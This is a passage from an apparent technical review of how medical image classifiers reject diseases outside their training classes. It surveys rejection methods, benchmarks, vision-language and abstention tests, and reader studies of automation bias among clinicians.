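Still, a weak rejector can be worth having when unlisted diseases are common. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an unlisted skin disease and the classifier is right about 80% of the others, close to Ge and Wang's result. With a penalty of 1 for any wrong label and 0.5 for a false rejection, the total penalty without a rejector is 360. OpenMax at the threshold described above would cut it to about 306, assuming it rejects images of listed diseases at the same rate whether the classifier labelled them correctly or not. If only 20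 patients had an unlisted disease, OpenMax would raise the total slightly, from 216 to 224.

### Recent methods and their gains

Liu and colleagues improved rejection by shaping the feature space during training. Their method places all features on a sphere and requires a margin between the known classes. It also scatters random points over the sphere and labels them "unknown". The classifier learns the known class where real images are dense and learns to reject in the gaps. AUROC rose from 64% for the softmax baseline to 79% on the retinal scans, and from 84% to 89% on the blood cells.

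Aditya and colleagues compared their simplex classifier with an earlier one that lacks the term based on *U*. They used five collections, including skin images, kidney cells and a separate set of skin photographs:

| Images | AUROC, earlier simplex | AUROC, with *U* term | Accuracy, earlier simplex | Accuracy, with *U* term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 89.1% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Retinal scans | 78.3% | 78.1% | 91.9% | 96.7% |
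| Skin images (DermaMNIST) | 79.1% | 81.3% | 85.6% | 83.2% |
| Kidney cells | 70.5% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 67.3% |
| Skin photographs | 70.9% | 74.8% | 86.3% | 89.1% |

Accuracy here covers only the known classes. Both classifiers also trained on everyday photographs as examples of outliers, so these are not pure tests of training on known classes. Aditya and colleagues also report results without those photographs. On the blood cells, the best AUROC with the *U* term alone was 88%, compared with 84% for a network with neither the term nor the photographs. On the skin photographs, the figures were 74% and 70%. On the kidney cells, no version without the everyday photographs exceeded 69%.

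The true gains are probably smaller than those in the table. The published results match favourable entries in the paper's own comparisons of weights for the training terms. For the kidney cells, 14 combinations of weights gave AUROCs from 64% to 74%, and the second-best reached only 72%. Developers can't choose weights this way for diseases they have never seen. The results for DIAS, a rival method, also contain a mistake. On three collections, its area under the OSCR curve is larger than its AUROC, which is impossible because the OSCR area also requires the model to label the known image correctly.

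Sharma and Mourya separated the effect of the training from that of the score. They trained the same kind of network in four ways, all without outliers: ordinary training, training with centres fixed in a simplex, training with centres fixed in another arrangement, and training with centres that could move. They applied up to 11 scores to each network. Ordinary training gave the best result on four of the five collections, including PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of bowel tissue. On PathMNIST, it reached 85%, compared with 82% for the best prototype network.

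On the blood cells, a simplex network did slightly better, with 87.4% against 87.0%. This difference means little, because the results varied by about ten points depending on which cell types were missing. The choice of score mattered more. In the network with movable centres, *U* had an AUROC of 72% on the blood cells, while softmax probability had 82%. On the bowel tissue, *U* did as well as any other score. All the networks had only eight features, far fewer than usual, so larger networks could give a different ranking.

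A class can also need more than one centre. Melanomas may be brown or pink, and a single centre between the two groups could lie in a region that contains neither. In *Openness-aware multi-prototype learning for open set medical diagnosis*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give each class several centres. They also generate artificial features of varying difficulty to represent unknown classes, and train the network to keep known images away from them. The method kept its accuracy on known classes and improved on earlier methods by about 1.5% in AUROC and 1.2% in OSCR area. These gains could be real if they appear consistently across the same splits, but they are small compared with the effect of changing which classes are unknown.

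### Whether results on everyday photographs carry over

Most rejection methods come from research on everyday photographs, and how well they rank there seems to be a poor predictor of how well they rank on medical images. In Sharma and Mourya's experiments, ordinary training with ODIN had the highest AUROC on all three collections of everyday photographs, but not on either medical collection.

Brain recordings provide similar evidence. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* compared seven scores on a network trained on common epileptic seizure types. On rare types, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC, at 66%, and softmax probability the lowest, at 55%. Two methods from 2025, GHOST and COSTARR, scored 59% and 61%, below the much simpler energy score at 64%. The leading scores were too close to rank reliably, but the newer methods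 showed no advantage.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) offers open benchmarks for OOD detection in medical imaging, which let researchers compare methods on medical images directly.

### Do more accurate classifiers reject better?

Vaze and colleagues claim that better classifiers of known classes are also better at finding unknown ones. This claim appeals to developers because they could measure accuracy on validation images and expect rejection to improve with it, without collecting images of unknown diseases.

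Comparisons between kinds of image support the claim. In Ge and Wang's results for OpenMax with the fewest hidden classes, the order is the same for both tasks:

| Images | F1 on known classes | AUROC for unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 95% | 97% |
| Skin | 80% | 85% |
| Retina | 69% | 77% |
| Chest X-ray | 44% | 59% |

However, this pattern doesn't show that making a classifier more accurate on known diseases would make it better at rejecting unknown ones. If known lung diseases look alike on an X-ray, an unknown one will probably look like them too, so both tasks are hard for the same reason.

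A fairer test compares methods on the same images. Liu and colleagues tested six methods on retinal scans in 2023, and accuracy and AUROC correlated at about 0.9 across them. Accuracy ranged from 94% to 97%, while AUROC ranged from 64% to 79%. This is good evidence for the claim, although six methods is a small sample and some were designed to improve both measures.

The same study also shows that rejection can improve even when accuracy does not. On the blood cells, Liu and colleagues tested their margin and their random "unknown" points separately and together. Accuracy stayed at 98.3% in every version, but AUROC rose from 84.7% with neither to 88.6% with both.

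In Aditya and colleagues' experiments, rejection improved while accuracy fell on two collections. On the kidney cells, the *U* term raised AUROC by four points but lowered accuracy by ten. Across the 14 combinations of weights they tried on these cells, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was about −0.5. The skin images showed a similar but smaller conflict. A hospital could easily be worse off with such a method, since the extra ordinary errors might outnumber the false acceptances it prevents.

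Accuracy is a reasonable first check, because a classifier that confuses the known diseases is unlikely to recognise an unknown one. It is much less useful for choosing between classifiers with similar accuracy.

### Hidden diseases and real unknown diseases

The diseases hidden in these experiments are often very different from those that developers leave out in practice. DermaMNIST has seven classes, and a random choice of three unknowns will include melanoma about three times in seven, but no one would build a skin cancer classifier without melanoma. Yu and Shi's choice is more realistic, because their known classes were the most common kinds of lesion. In some other collections, the hidden classes are not diseases. The classes in BloodMNIST are normal cells from people without blood disorders, and those in the kidney collection are also types of cell.

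Unusually, the seizure study tested both kinds of unknown. Its known classes were four seizure types with at least 12 patients each, and four rarer types served as real unknowns. The researchers also removed each common type from training in turn. Averaged over the seven scores, AUROC was 62% for the rare types and 57% for the hidden common ones. On average, hiding common classes therefore made the task look harder than it was. This may not hold for images, because two of the common seizure types are defined partly by a lack of distinctive features, which makes them especially hard to recognise as new.

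Differences between patients can also distort the comparison. The network had not been trained on recordings from anyone with a rare seizure type, so its scores might have reflected an unfamiliar person rather than an unfamiliar seizure. The researchers reduced this problem by also drawing the known test recordings from new patients. Ge and Wang appear to have divided their data by image rather than by patient, and their 112,120 chest X-rays came from 30,805 people. If the known test images included people from the training set, the classifier could have rated those images as familiar for reasons unrelated to disease.

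The mix of test cases is also artificial. Yu and Shi's test had 592 unknown images and 1,410 known ones, so unknowns made up about 30%. Ge and Wang fixed the ratio in advance. Neither study estimated what proportion of cases in a clinic would be unknown.

None of these experiments followed patients or measured the consequences of a wrong label. AUROC gives the same weight to a rash that scores higher than a known disease as to a rare cancer that does. A method could therefore raise its AUROC by rejecting more scars while still accepting every Merkel cell carcinoma as a known disease. Risk ratings like those Roy and colleagues collected would reveal this, but these experiments don't weight unknown classes by how dangerous they are.

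## Experiments with example outliers and text descriptions

Most of the classifiers in the previous section learned only from known diseases, but developers often have other data they can use. A hospital archive may hold a few images each of many rare diseases, which is too few to train a classifier to diagnose them but may be enough to train it to reject them. Developers can also use text, because a model that has learned to connect images with words can look for a disease by name without any labelled images of it.

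### Training on some rare diseases and testing on others

Roy and colleagues tested the use of rare images in detail. Their known classes were 26 skin conditions with at least 100 cases each, and their outliers were the other 199 conditions in the same collection. They divided the outliers by condition, so the network had never trained on any of the rare diseases in the test.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
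|---|---|---|---|
| Known conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Cases of known conditions | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases of rare conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

No patient appears in more than one set. The validation set has its own rare conditions, which avoids the overlap between tuning and test diseases that probably occurred in Ge and Wang's study. The known and rare cases also come from the same group of clinics, so the network can't easily tell them apart by differences between cameras.

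The training and test sets contain different rare conditions, but some are closely related. For example, pemphigus vulgaris in the training set and bullous pemphigoid in the test set are both autoimmune blistering diseases. The experiment therefore measures how well a network rejects new rare diseases after learning from somewhat similar ones. Roy and colleagues think their test may be harder than real use, since a clinic would also see some of the rare diseases from the training set. A disease unrelated to any in the training set could be harder to reject than those in the test.

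### Outlier exposure, reject classes and the hierarchical loss

Outlier exposure keeps the 26 outputs and trains the network to be unsure about outliers. For each outlier image, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

*L*_outlier = −(1/26) Σ log *p*(*c*|*x*), summed over the 26 known classes

This penalty is smallest when the model gives every class a probability of 1/26, or about 4%. If this training generalizes to new rare diseases, the model's highest class probability for them will also be low, and a threshold can reject them.

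A reject class is a 27th output that the network learns to choose for any outlier, and its probability serves as the rejection score. But this one class has to cover tattoos, burns, drug rashes and cancers, which have little in common except that they belong to none of the other 26 classes.

Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output, even if it had only one or two cases. The network has 94 outputs in total, and the rejection score is the sum of the 68 rare ones:

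*p*(out|*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*|*x*), summed over the 68 rare classes

Their hierarchical outlier detection loss has two parts:

*L* = *L*_fine + λ*L*_coarse

*L*_fine is the negative log of the probability of the correct condition. *L*_coarse is the negative log of the probability of the correct group, known or rare, and λ sets the weight of *L*_coarse.

Suppose that, for a training case of pemphigus vulgaris, the network assigns a probability of 0.1 to that condition, 0.5 to the other 67 rare conditions combined, and 0.4 to the known conditions combined. *L*_fine is 2.30 and *L*_coarse is 0.51, so with λ at 0.1 the loss is 2.35. If the network had assigned that 0.5 to known conditions instead, *L*_fine would be the same but *L*_coarse would rise to 2.30, for a loss of 2.53. The coarse term therefore penalizes the network less for confusing a rare disease with another rare disease than for confusing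 it with a known one.

Adding up the probabilities of the rare conditions to get a rejection score helps when the network has no output for a disease. Given an image of bullous pemphigoid, for example, the network might assign 0.3 to eczema and a total of 0.6 to a dozen rare conditions. Eczema has the largest single probability, but the rejection score is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject the case.

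In *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a summary for general readers, Guha Roy and Ren (2022) report that training a model to sort cases into known and rare and to choose a condition at the same time worked better than sorting first and choosing afterwards.

### How much the outliers helped

The table gives the results on the test set. Accuracy covers only the known conditions and uses the network's best guess among the 26, even if the network would have rejected the case.

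| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No outliers in training** | | | |
| Softmax probability | 72.1% | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| **With outliers in training** | | | |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| One reject class | 75.6% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, no coarse part | 78.3% | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
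| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 80.7% | 50.5% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 83.0% | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Outlier exposure added less than one point of AUROC. The reject class did better, and giving each rare condition its own output added another 2.7 points. The coarse part of the loss added only 1.1 points of AUROC but lowered FPR95 by seven points. With λ set to 1, the network mostly learned to separate known from rare conditions, and its accuracy on known conditions fell to about half. Roy and colleagues appear to have chosen λ = 0.1 after seeing these test results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

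The rare cases also made the network better at diagnosing the known conditions. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 75.6% when the rare conditions had their own outputs, perhaps because learning to tell them apart gave the network more detailed features.

The last row averages the scores of five networks, which the researchers chose from 40 candidates by performance on the validation set. Three started from a network trained on a very large collection of everyday photographs, and two from a network trained on unlabelled skin images. This mixed group did better than groups of five networks of the same type, which reached 81.6% at best.

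### What an FPR95 of 61.4% means

Roy and colleagues do not state whether known or rare cases are the positive class, and the two readings describe very different systems. The table shows both readings for the 1,192 known and 937 rare cases in the test.

| Positive class | Known cases rejected | Rare cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 732 (61.4%) | 47 (5%) |
| Known | 60 (5%) | 575 (61.4%) |

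They describe AUROC as a measure of performance "for outliers using the OOD score", which suggests that rare cases are the positive class. If so, a clinic that wanted to catch 95% of unlisted diseases would have to withhold a diagnosis from three in five patients with listed ones.

Both readings may be roughly correct. If the scores of known and rare cases followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 83% would give an FPR95 of 62% under either convention. The real curves probably differ in width, but the best system in the experiment clearly can't keep nearly all the known cases and reject most of the rare ones at the same threshold.

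### Known conditions sometimes lost out

In the main comparison, the hierarchical loss improved both AUROC and accuracy over a single reject class. That was not true for networks with other starting points. Roy and colleagues compared four:

- ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs.
- BiT-L, a network trained on a much larger collection of photographs.
- SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, here partly of skin, by matching altered copies of the same picture.
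- MICLe, which matches different pictures of the same patient's condition.

| Starting point | AUROC, one reject class | AUROC, hierarchical | Accuracy, one reject class | Accuracy, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 77.0% | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| BiT-L | 75.6% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| SimCLR | 75.2% | 77.2% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| MICLe | 76.7% | 78.8% | 74.4% | 70.7% |

For three of the four, accuracy fell by two to five points. The researchers kept the version of each network with the best AUROC on the validation set, and suggest that accuracy peaked at a different stage of training.

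SimCLR's higher AUROC may not make up for its lower accuracy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have unlisted diseases, and a clinic sets the threshold to reject a quarter of the 800 listed cases. Under the bell-curve assumption, SimCLR's gain of two AUROC points would prevent about seven false acceptances. Its loss of 5.3 points of accuracy would add about 32 ordinary errors among the 600 listed cases that the system still labels. The change would be worthwhile only if a false acceptance were more than four times as harmful as an ordinary error.

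### More rare diseases in training

Roy and colleagues also varied the number of rare conditions in the training set.

| Rare conditions | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72.1% |
| 17 | 230 | 73.1% |
| 34 | 483 | 77.4% |
| 51 | 768 | 78.7% |
| 68 | 1,111 | 79.4% |

They see no plateau and expect further gains from more conditions, but the results support this only weakly. The last 17 conditions added 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. The number of conditions and the number of cases also rose together, so the experiment can't show whether a hospital should collect more kinds of rare disease or more examples of each.

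Still, the results are some evidence that known unknowns can teach a classifier to reject unknown unknowns. Training on 68 rare conditions helped the network reject 65 others, but a random rare case got a higher rejection score than a random known one only about four times in five.

### Dangerous diseases and the total penalty

The most encouraging result on harm concerns the rare conditions that dermatologists had rated as high-risk. The baseline is an ensemble of five ImageNet networks with a single reject class.

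| Worst outcome without treatment | Rare cases | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, final ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 64 | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium risk | 296 | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Low risk | 577 | 75.1% | 83.3% |

If dangerous unlisted diseases are easier to reject, false acceptances will do less harm on average than we would expect from the overall AUROC. But with 64 cases, the margin of error on 89.2% is about five points either way, and a few distinctive diseases could account for much of the result. The 94.3% for people with the darkest skin comes from only 18 rare cases and 28 known ones.

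Roy and colleagues then added up their penalties of 1 for a wrong label and 0.5 for a false rejection. The final ensemble had a lower total than the baseline whatever share of rare cases the threshold caught. The researchers don't report how many known cases the ensemble rejected at its best threshold, which caught 92% of rare cases. The equal-width bell curves give a rough estimate of just over half. This seems reasonable, since the same curves predict that the best threshold would catch 93% of rare cases, close to the actual 92%.

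The next table uses the same curves to estimate results for a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have unlisted diseases, a smaller share than in the test. The estimates assume that the ensemble correctly classifies 76.3% of the listed cases at every threshold.

| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections | Ordinary errors | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 200 | 0 | 190 | 390 |
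| Catches 74% of unlisted cases | 52 | 190 | 145 | 292 |
| Catches 92% of unlisted cases | 16 | 418 | 91 | 315 |

Either threshold is better than none, but the looser one is better for this clinic because it rejects fewer than half as many patients with listed diseases as the stricter one. The stricter threshold would be better if a false acceptance were more than about 1.6 times as bad as an ordinary error.

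### Everyday photographs as outliers

Many developers have no archive of rare diseases and use everyday photographs as outliers instead. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, trained a system this way on retinal photographs, skin images and microscope images of bowel tissue. They tested it on five kinds of input it should reject and measured its performance by AUROC.

| Input to reject | Retina | Skin | Bowel tissue |
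|---|---|---|---|
| Classes left out of training | 60% | 54% | 69% |
| Damaged images of known classes | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Related images from another source | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| Less closely related medical images | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Everyday photographs | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Average | 91% | 87% | 90% |

Only the first row measures open-set recognition, and there the system does barely better than chance on skin images, although the averages look excellent. At a threshold that kept 95% of known skin images, it accepted 95% of the unknown ones. Older methods did even worse. Standard outlier exposure had an AUROC of 45% on skin, so it tended to rate unknown images as more familiar than known ones.

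Some of the high scores would also count as failures under the definitions used here. The related skin images are smartphone photographs of lesions, including similar cancers. A system that rejects nearly all of them has learned to reject smartphone photographs, so a patient with a listed cancer photographed this way would get a false rejection.

The test of new classes also has problems. The skin classes that Anudeep and Sundaresan list as left out are moles, which no real developer would omit, and melanoma, which they also list as known. In the left-out list, "melanoma" is probably a misprint for squamous cell carcinoma, the only one of the eight ISIC diagnoses missing from both lists. In the bowel images, the new classes are empty background, debris and normal tissue.

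Everyday photographs probably help little with unlisted diseases because telling a skin lesion from a picture of a dog requires no knowledge of skin. However, Aditya and colleagues got better rejection of unfamiliar kidney cells when they added such photographs. A direct comparison would train the same network once with rare diseases and once with photographs. Anudeep and Sundaresan did not test the hierarchical loss.

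### Rare diseases that are on the list

Anudeep and Sundaresan designed their system mainly for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. A known disease with 30 training images often gets low scores, as unknown diseases do, so a single threshold will reject patients with the rarest known diseases before those with common ones. Their system trains three classifiers, one suited to common classes, one to rare classes and one to an even mix, and uses a separate network for rejection.

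This helped more clearly with the known diseases than with the unknown ones. Balanced accuracy was 51% on the retinal photographs, compared with 44% for the best earlier method, and 67% on the skin images, compared with 66%.

*Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning for Long-Tailed Medical Datasets* (Kareem, Lahoud and colleagues, 2025) also uses unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect. In semi-supervised learning, the network typically predicts labels for these images and then trains on its predictions. If some of the images show unlisted diseases, this training can lead the network to make false acceptances. Kareem and colleagues adjust both the features and the final layer to reduce the advantage of common classes. They report better accuracy on known and unknown classes in two collections of skin images and one of kidney cells.

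### Training across hospitals

One hospital may have too few images to learn from, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing them. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends only the network's parameters to a central server, which averages them. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *FedOSS*, added a way to create artificial unknowns without moving any patient's image:

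1. Each hospital also trains a small classifier of its own, which the server shares with the others. If these classifiers disagree about an image, it probably lies near a boundary between classes.
2. The hospital alters such images until they cross the boundary, and labels the results "unknown".
3. The server collects the mean and covariance of these artificial unknowns near each known class and combines them across hospitals.
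4. Each hospital draws further artificial unknowns from the outer edges of the combined distributions.

The combined mean near class *k* is the average of the hospitals' means, weighted by how many artificial unknowns each one made:

μₖ = Σ (*N*ₖʰ/*N*ₖ) μₖʰ, summed over hospitals *h*

Here *N*ₖʰ is hospital *h*'s number of artificial unknowns near the class and *N*ₖ is the total.

On images from inside the digestive tract, with six known and nine unknown classes, the method raised F1 by 13.6 points over softmax and by 3.4 points over another leading method. On three-dimensional scans of body organs, its accuracy fell by only two points, to 78%, when the unknown classes increased from four to seven and the known ones fell from seven to four. The same change lowered the accuracy of a competing method, which blends known images to imitate unknown ones, by 26 points.

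Zhu and colleagues simulated the hospitals in these experiments by dividing each public collection unevenly among eight or 16 sites, so the sites did not differ in equipment or patients as real hospitals do. The unknown classes in two of the three collections were organs and normal blood cells. The sites also shared one list of known classes. In practice, a disease common at one hospital might be absent from another's records, and its images could serve as real outliers, but the study does not test this.

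### Matching images to disease names

A vision-language model learns from pairs of images and text, such as X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. Training makes the lists similar when the image and text belong together. To look for a new disease, a user types its name, and the model measures how well the name matches the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the disease.

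*Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested this on chest X-rays. Teams had 142,928 training images with labels for 30 findings. In the second task, they had to detect six findings for which the organisers gave no training labels: swollen lymph nodes, air pockets in the lung, goitre, infarction, low bone density and scoliosis. Radiologists labelled the test images, 305 of which came from the same Spanish archive as the training images.

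| Second task | Mean average precision | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.43 | 81% | 0.12 |
| Second place | 0.31 | 67% | 0.20 |
| Third place | 0.22 | 59% | 0.17 |
| Three teams tied for fifth | 0.17 | 50% | 0.23 |

AUROC means something different here than in the rest of this section. It is the chance that an X-ray with a given finding, such as scoliosis, gets a higher score for that finding than an X-ray without it, averaged over the six findings. The winner's 81% is respectable for findings without training labels, though the same team reached 93% on the 30 labelled ones. The 81% can't be compared with the 83% of Roy's ensemble, which measures how well a system separates known from unknown.

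The F1 column shows how hard it is to turn these scores into decisions. The organisers counted a finding as detected if its score was above 0.5. The winning team had the lowest F1 in the table, and the three teams that ranked images no better than chance had the highest. The winner's scores for unlabelled findings probably rarely exceeded 0.5. A better threshold would have helped, but choosing one requires labelled examples.

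Dong and colleagues credit the winner's success to large-scale training on images and text. This is plausible, but they infer it largely from the team's strong results on both tasks, and the contest did not compare the same system with and without such training. Such a model may also have learned about scoliosis from reports elsewhere, so "unseen" means only that the contest's training labels left it out.

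### Why naming a new disease is not the same as rejecting it

The organisers of the X-ray contest chose the six names in advance, and every image in the 305-image test set showed at least one of those findings. No system had to detect that an X-ray showed something outside all 36 names. For open-set recognition, the six findings were six more known classes with less training data, although the organisers describe the second task as "open-world".

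Suppose a model compares a photograph of psoriasis with the names of the eight ISIC diagnoses. The similarity is 0.24 for basal cell carcinoma and 0.20 for each of the others. Models of this type commonly multiply the similarities by about 100 before softmax, which gives carcinoma a probability of 89%. If someone adds the word "psoriasis" and its similarity is 0.29, psoriasis gets 99%. The model could already match the photograph to the right disease, but it falsely accepted the photograph as carcinoma until someone supplied the disease's name.

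Adding names is still valuable. A hospital could list hundreds of rare diseases with little effort, and could add a newly described one before it had any images. Each disease the model can recognize from its name is no longer an unknown. However, a longer list also gives the model more wrong names to choose from, and it can't include a disease that nobody has described.

Chest X-ray systems usually score each finding separately instead of using softmax, so they can give every finding a low score. But a healthy X-ray gets the same result, so a doctor may be wrongly reassured about a patient whose lung disease isn't on the system's list.

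### Tests with "none of the above"

A more direct test gives a model an image and a list of answers that omits the right one, with "none of the above" as an option. *Dr. No* (2026) uses MM-UPD, a set of general questions of this kind, each of which has one version with the right answer on the list and one without it. A model gets credit for "dual accuracy" only if it answers the first version correctly and abstains on the second, so a model that always abstains scores zero.

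The same design would suit medicine well. A researcher could show a model the same photograph of psoriasis twice, once with psoriasis among the options and once without it, and count false rejections in the first case and false acceptances in the second. Published results of this kind for medical images are hard to find, so the nearest evidence comes from other fields.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested open models on photographs of birds and dogs. When the correct species or breed was missing from the options, so that "none of the above" was the only right answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 3% of the time for birds and 4% for dogs. InternVL 2.5-8B chose it 18% and 34% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

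The wording of the instructions can greatly affect the results. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared a standard instruction to abstain with a much stronger one. On what appear to be the unanswerable questions, the stronger instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 1% to 42% and GPT-5's from 5% to 37%. On the answerable questions, Claude's score barely changed, but GPT-5's fell from 68% to 62%. The strength of the instruction therefore works rather like a rejection threshold, except that a hospital can't set it numerically. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

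*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested abstention by covering the main lesion in 200 skin images and asking MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, for a diagnosis. The model failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, the label that the 2019 contest algorithms often gave to inflammatory disease. When the prompt told the model to describe the image before deciding, its abstention rate rose from 12% to 72%.

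Covering a lesion tests whether a model can detect missing evidence, which is a different task from detecting that a clearly visible disease isn't among its classes. A model could learn to abstain whenever no lesion is visible and still classify a clear photograph of psoriasis, a disease outside its classes, as a carcinoma.

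## Reader studies and clinical deployments

In most clinics, a doctor sees a classifier's label before anyone acts on it. If the software labels psoriasis as basal cell carcinoma and the doctor recognises the psoriasis, the doctor loses only a few seconds. The error harms the patient only if the doctor follows the label or the clinic lets the software decide alone. Studies of automation bias have measured how often doctors follow wrong advice from software. Nearly all of them used wrong advice about diseases the software could name, so they provide only indirect evidence about open-set errors.

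### Wrong advice about known diseases

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, just over half of them certified dermatologists, to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions. The participants answered first alone, then with help from a network trained on seven diagnoses. When they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

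The researchers then imitated a faulty system. Whenever the network's top diagnosis was right, they rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The 155 participants in this part of the study had a median gain of 9.5% with the genuine output and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output. The faulty advice misled experts as well as beginners.

Tschandl and colleagues mention images from outside the training domain as one possible cause of such faults. But the images in this test all showed one of the network's seven diagnoses, so the right answer was always among its options and the simulated errors were ordinary errors.

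The drop was larger in a study of mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
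|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap probably reflects how much the right suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A wrong BI-RADS category is again an ordinary error, since every category on the scale was available.

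Explanations don't obviously solve the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step, which made them wrong but plausible. According to the article, AI can make its errors more persuasive.

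### Missed findings and false alarms

A 2026 study used real mistakes made by a commercial mammography product. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. In the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In the 14 cases where it marked something harmless, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

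The readers were therefore much worse at noticing what the software had missed, but they could dismiss its false alarms. The marks may have helped by focusing their attention on a few places. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, and only two did with it.

The study also tracked eye movements. AuntMinnie reports shorter fixations on cases with missed cancers. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on what appears to be the same study, instead reports shorter fixations on cases with false alarms. The difference in fixation time was only 0.02 seconds, so the finding matters little either way.

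This result is relevant to unlisted diseases because detection software often marks nothing when one is present. If readers react to an unlisted disease as they did to the missed cancers, a blank result could be more dangerous than a wrong label. But the software was meant to find the kind of cancers it missed, so the study does not test this directly.

Doctors sometimes accept false alarms. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the software in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. The article also gives 30% as the share of false alarms they did not follow, so the 76% and 30% figures cannot both be right. The software's errors in this study, too, involved findings on its list.

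With AI help, agreement between the ultrasound readers rose from 26% to 72%, and their AUROC rose from 69% to 90%. Higher agreement could make a second opinion less useful, because two doctors who consult the same software may make the same mistake if it mislabels a disease.

The closest experiment to an open-set error is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variants that resemble an aneurysm, such as an infundibulum (a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins) or an artery that divides and rejoins.

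On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers chose it 19 times both with and without AI.

Labelling a harmless variant as an aneurysm is similar to labelling psoriasis as a carcinoma, because in both cases the software has no label for what the image shows. The comparison is inexact because the aneurysm software could correctly have marked nothing, and its developers may have trained it on scans that included such variants. The groups were small, so luck could partly explain why the experts seemed unaffected by the software's errors.

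Wrong advice can also change a patient's care even when the doctor has understood the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, who are doctors in training, with wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose a wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of evaluations. A study that records only diagnoses could therefore underestimate the harm.

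### Would an unlisted disease be harder to catch?

The average harm from a wrong label depends on how often doctors follow it. If doctors follow a fraction *f* of wrong labels of some kind, and each one they follow does harm *h*, the average harm per wrong label is *f* × *h*. As a hypothetical example, if doctors followed 60% of the wrong labels on unlisted diseases and 30% of those on listed ones, and *h* were the same for both, a false acceptance would do twice as much harm on average as an ordinary error.

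Some of Tschandl and colleagues' results suggest that *f* could be higher for unlisted diseases. When participants kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's first choice, the network had typically ranked theirs second or third. An unlisted disease has no rank, so the list gives no support to a doctor who suspects one. Participants also changed their minds more often when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs, and a closed-set classifier can give a listed disease a very high probability when the patient has a disease it never learned.

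Experts who disagreed with the network's first choice also changed their diagnosis more often when they had not been confident (54% of the time) than when they had (30%). Few doctors are likely to be confident about a disease they have rarely seen.

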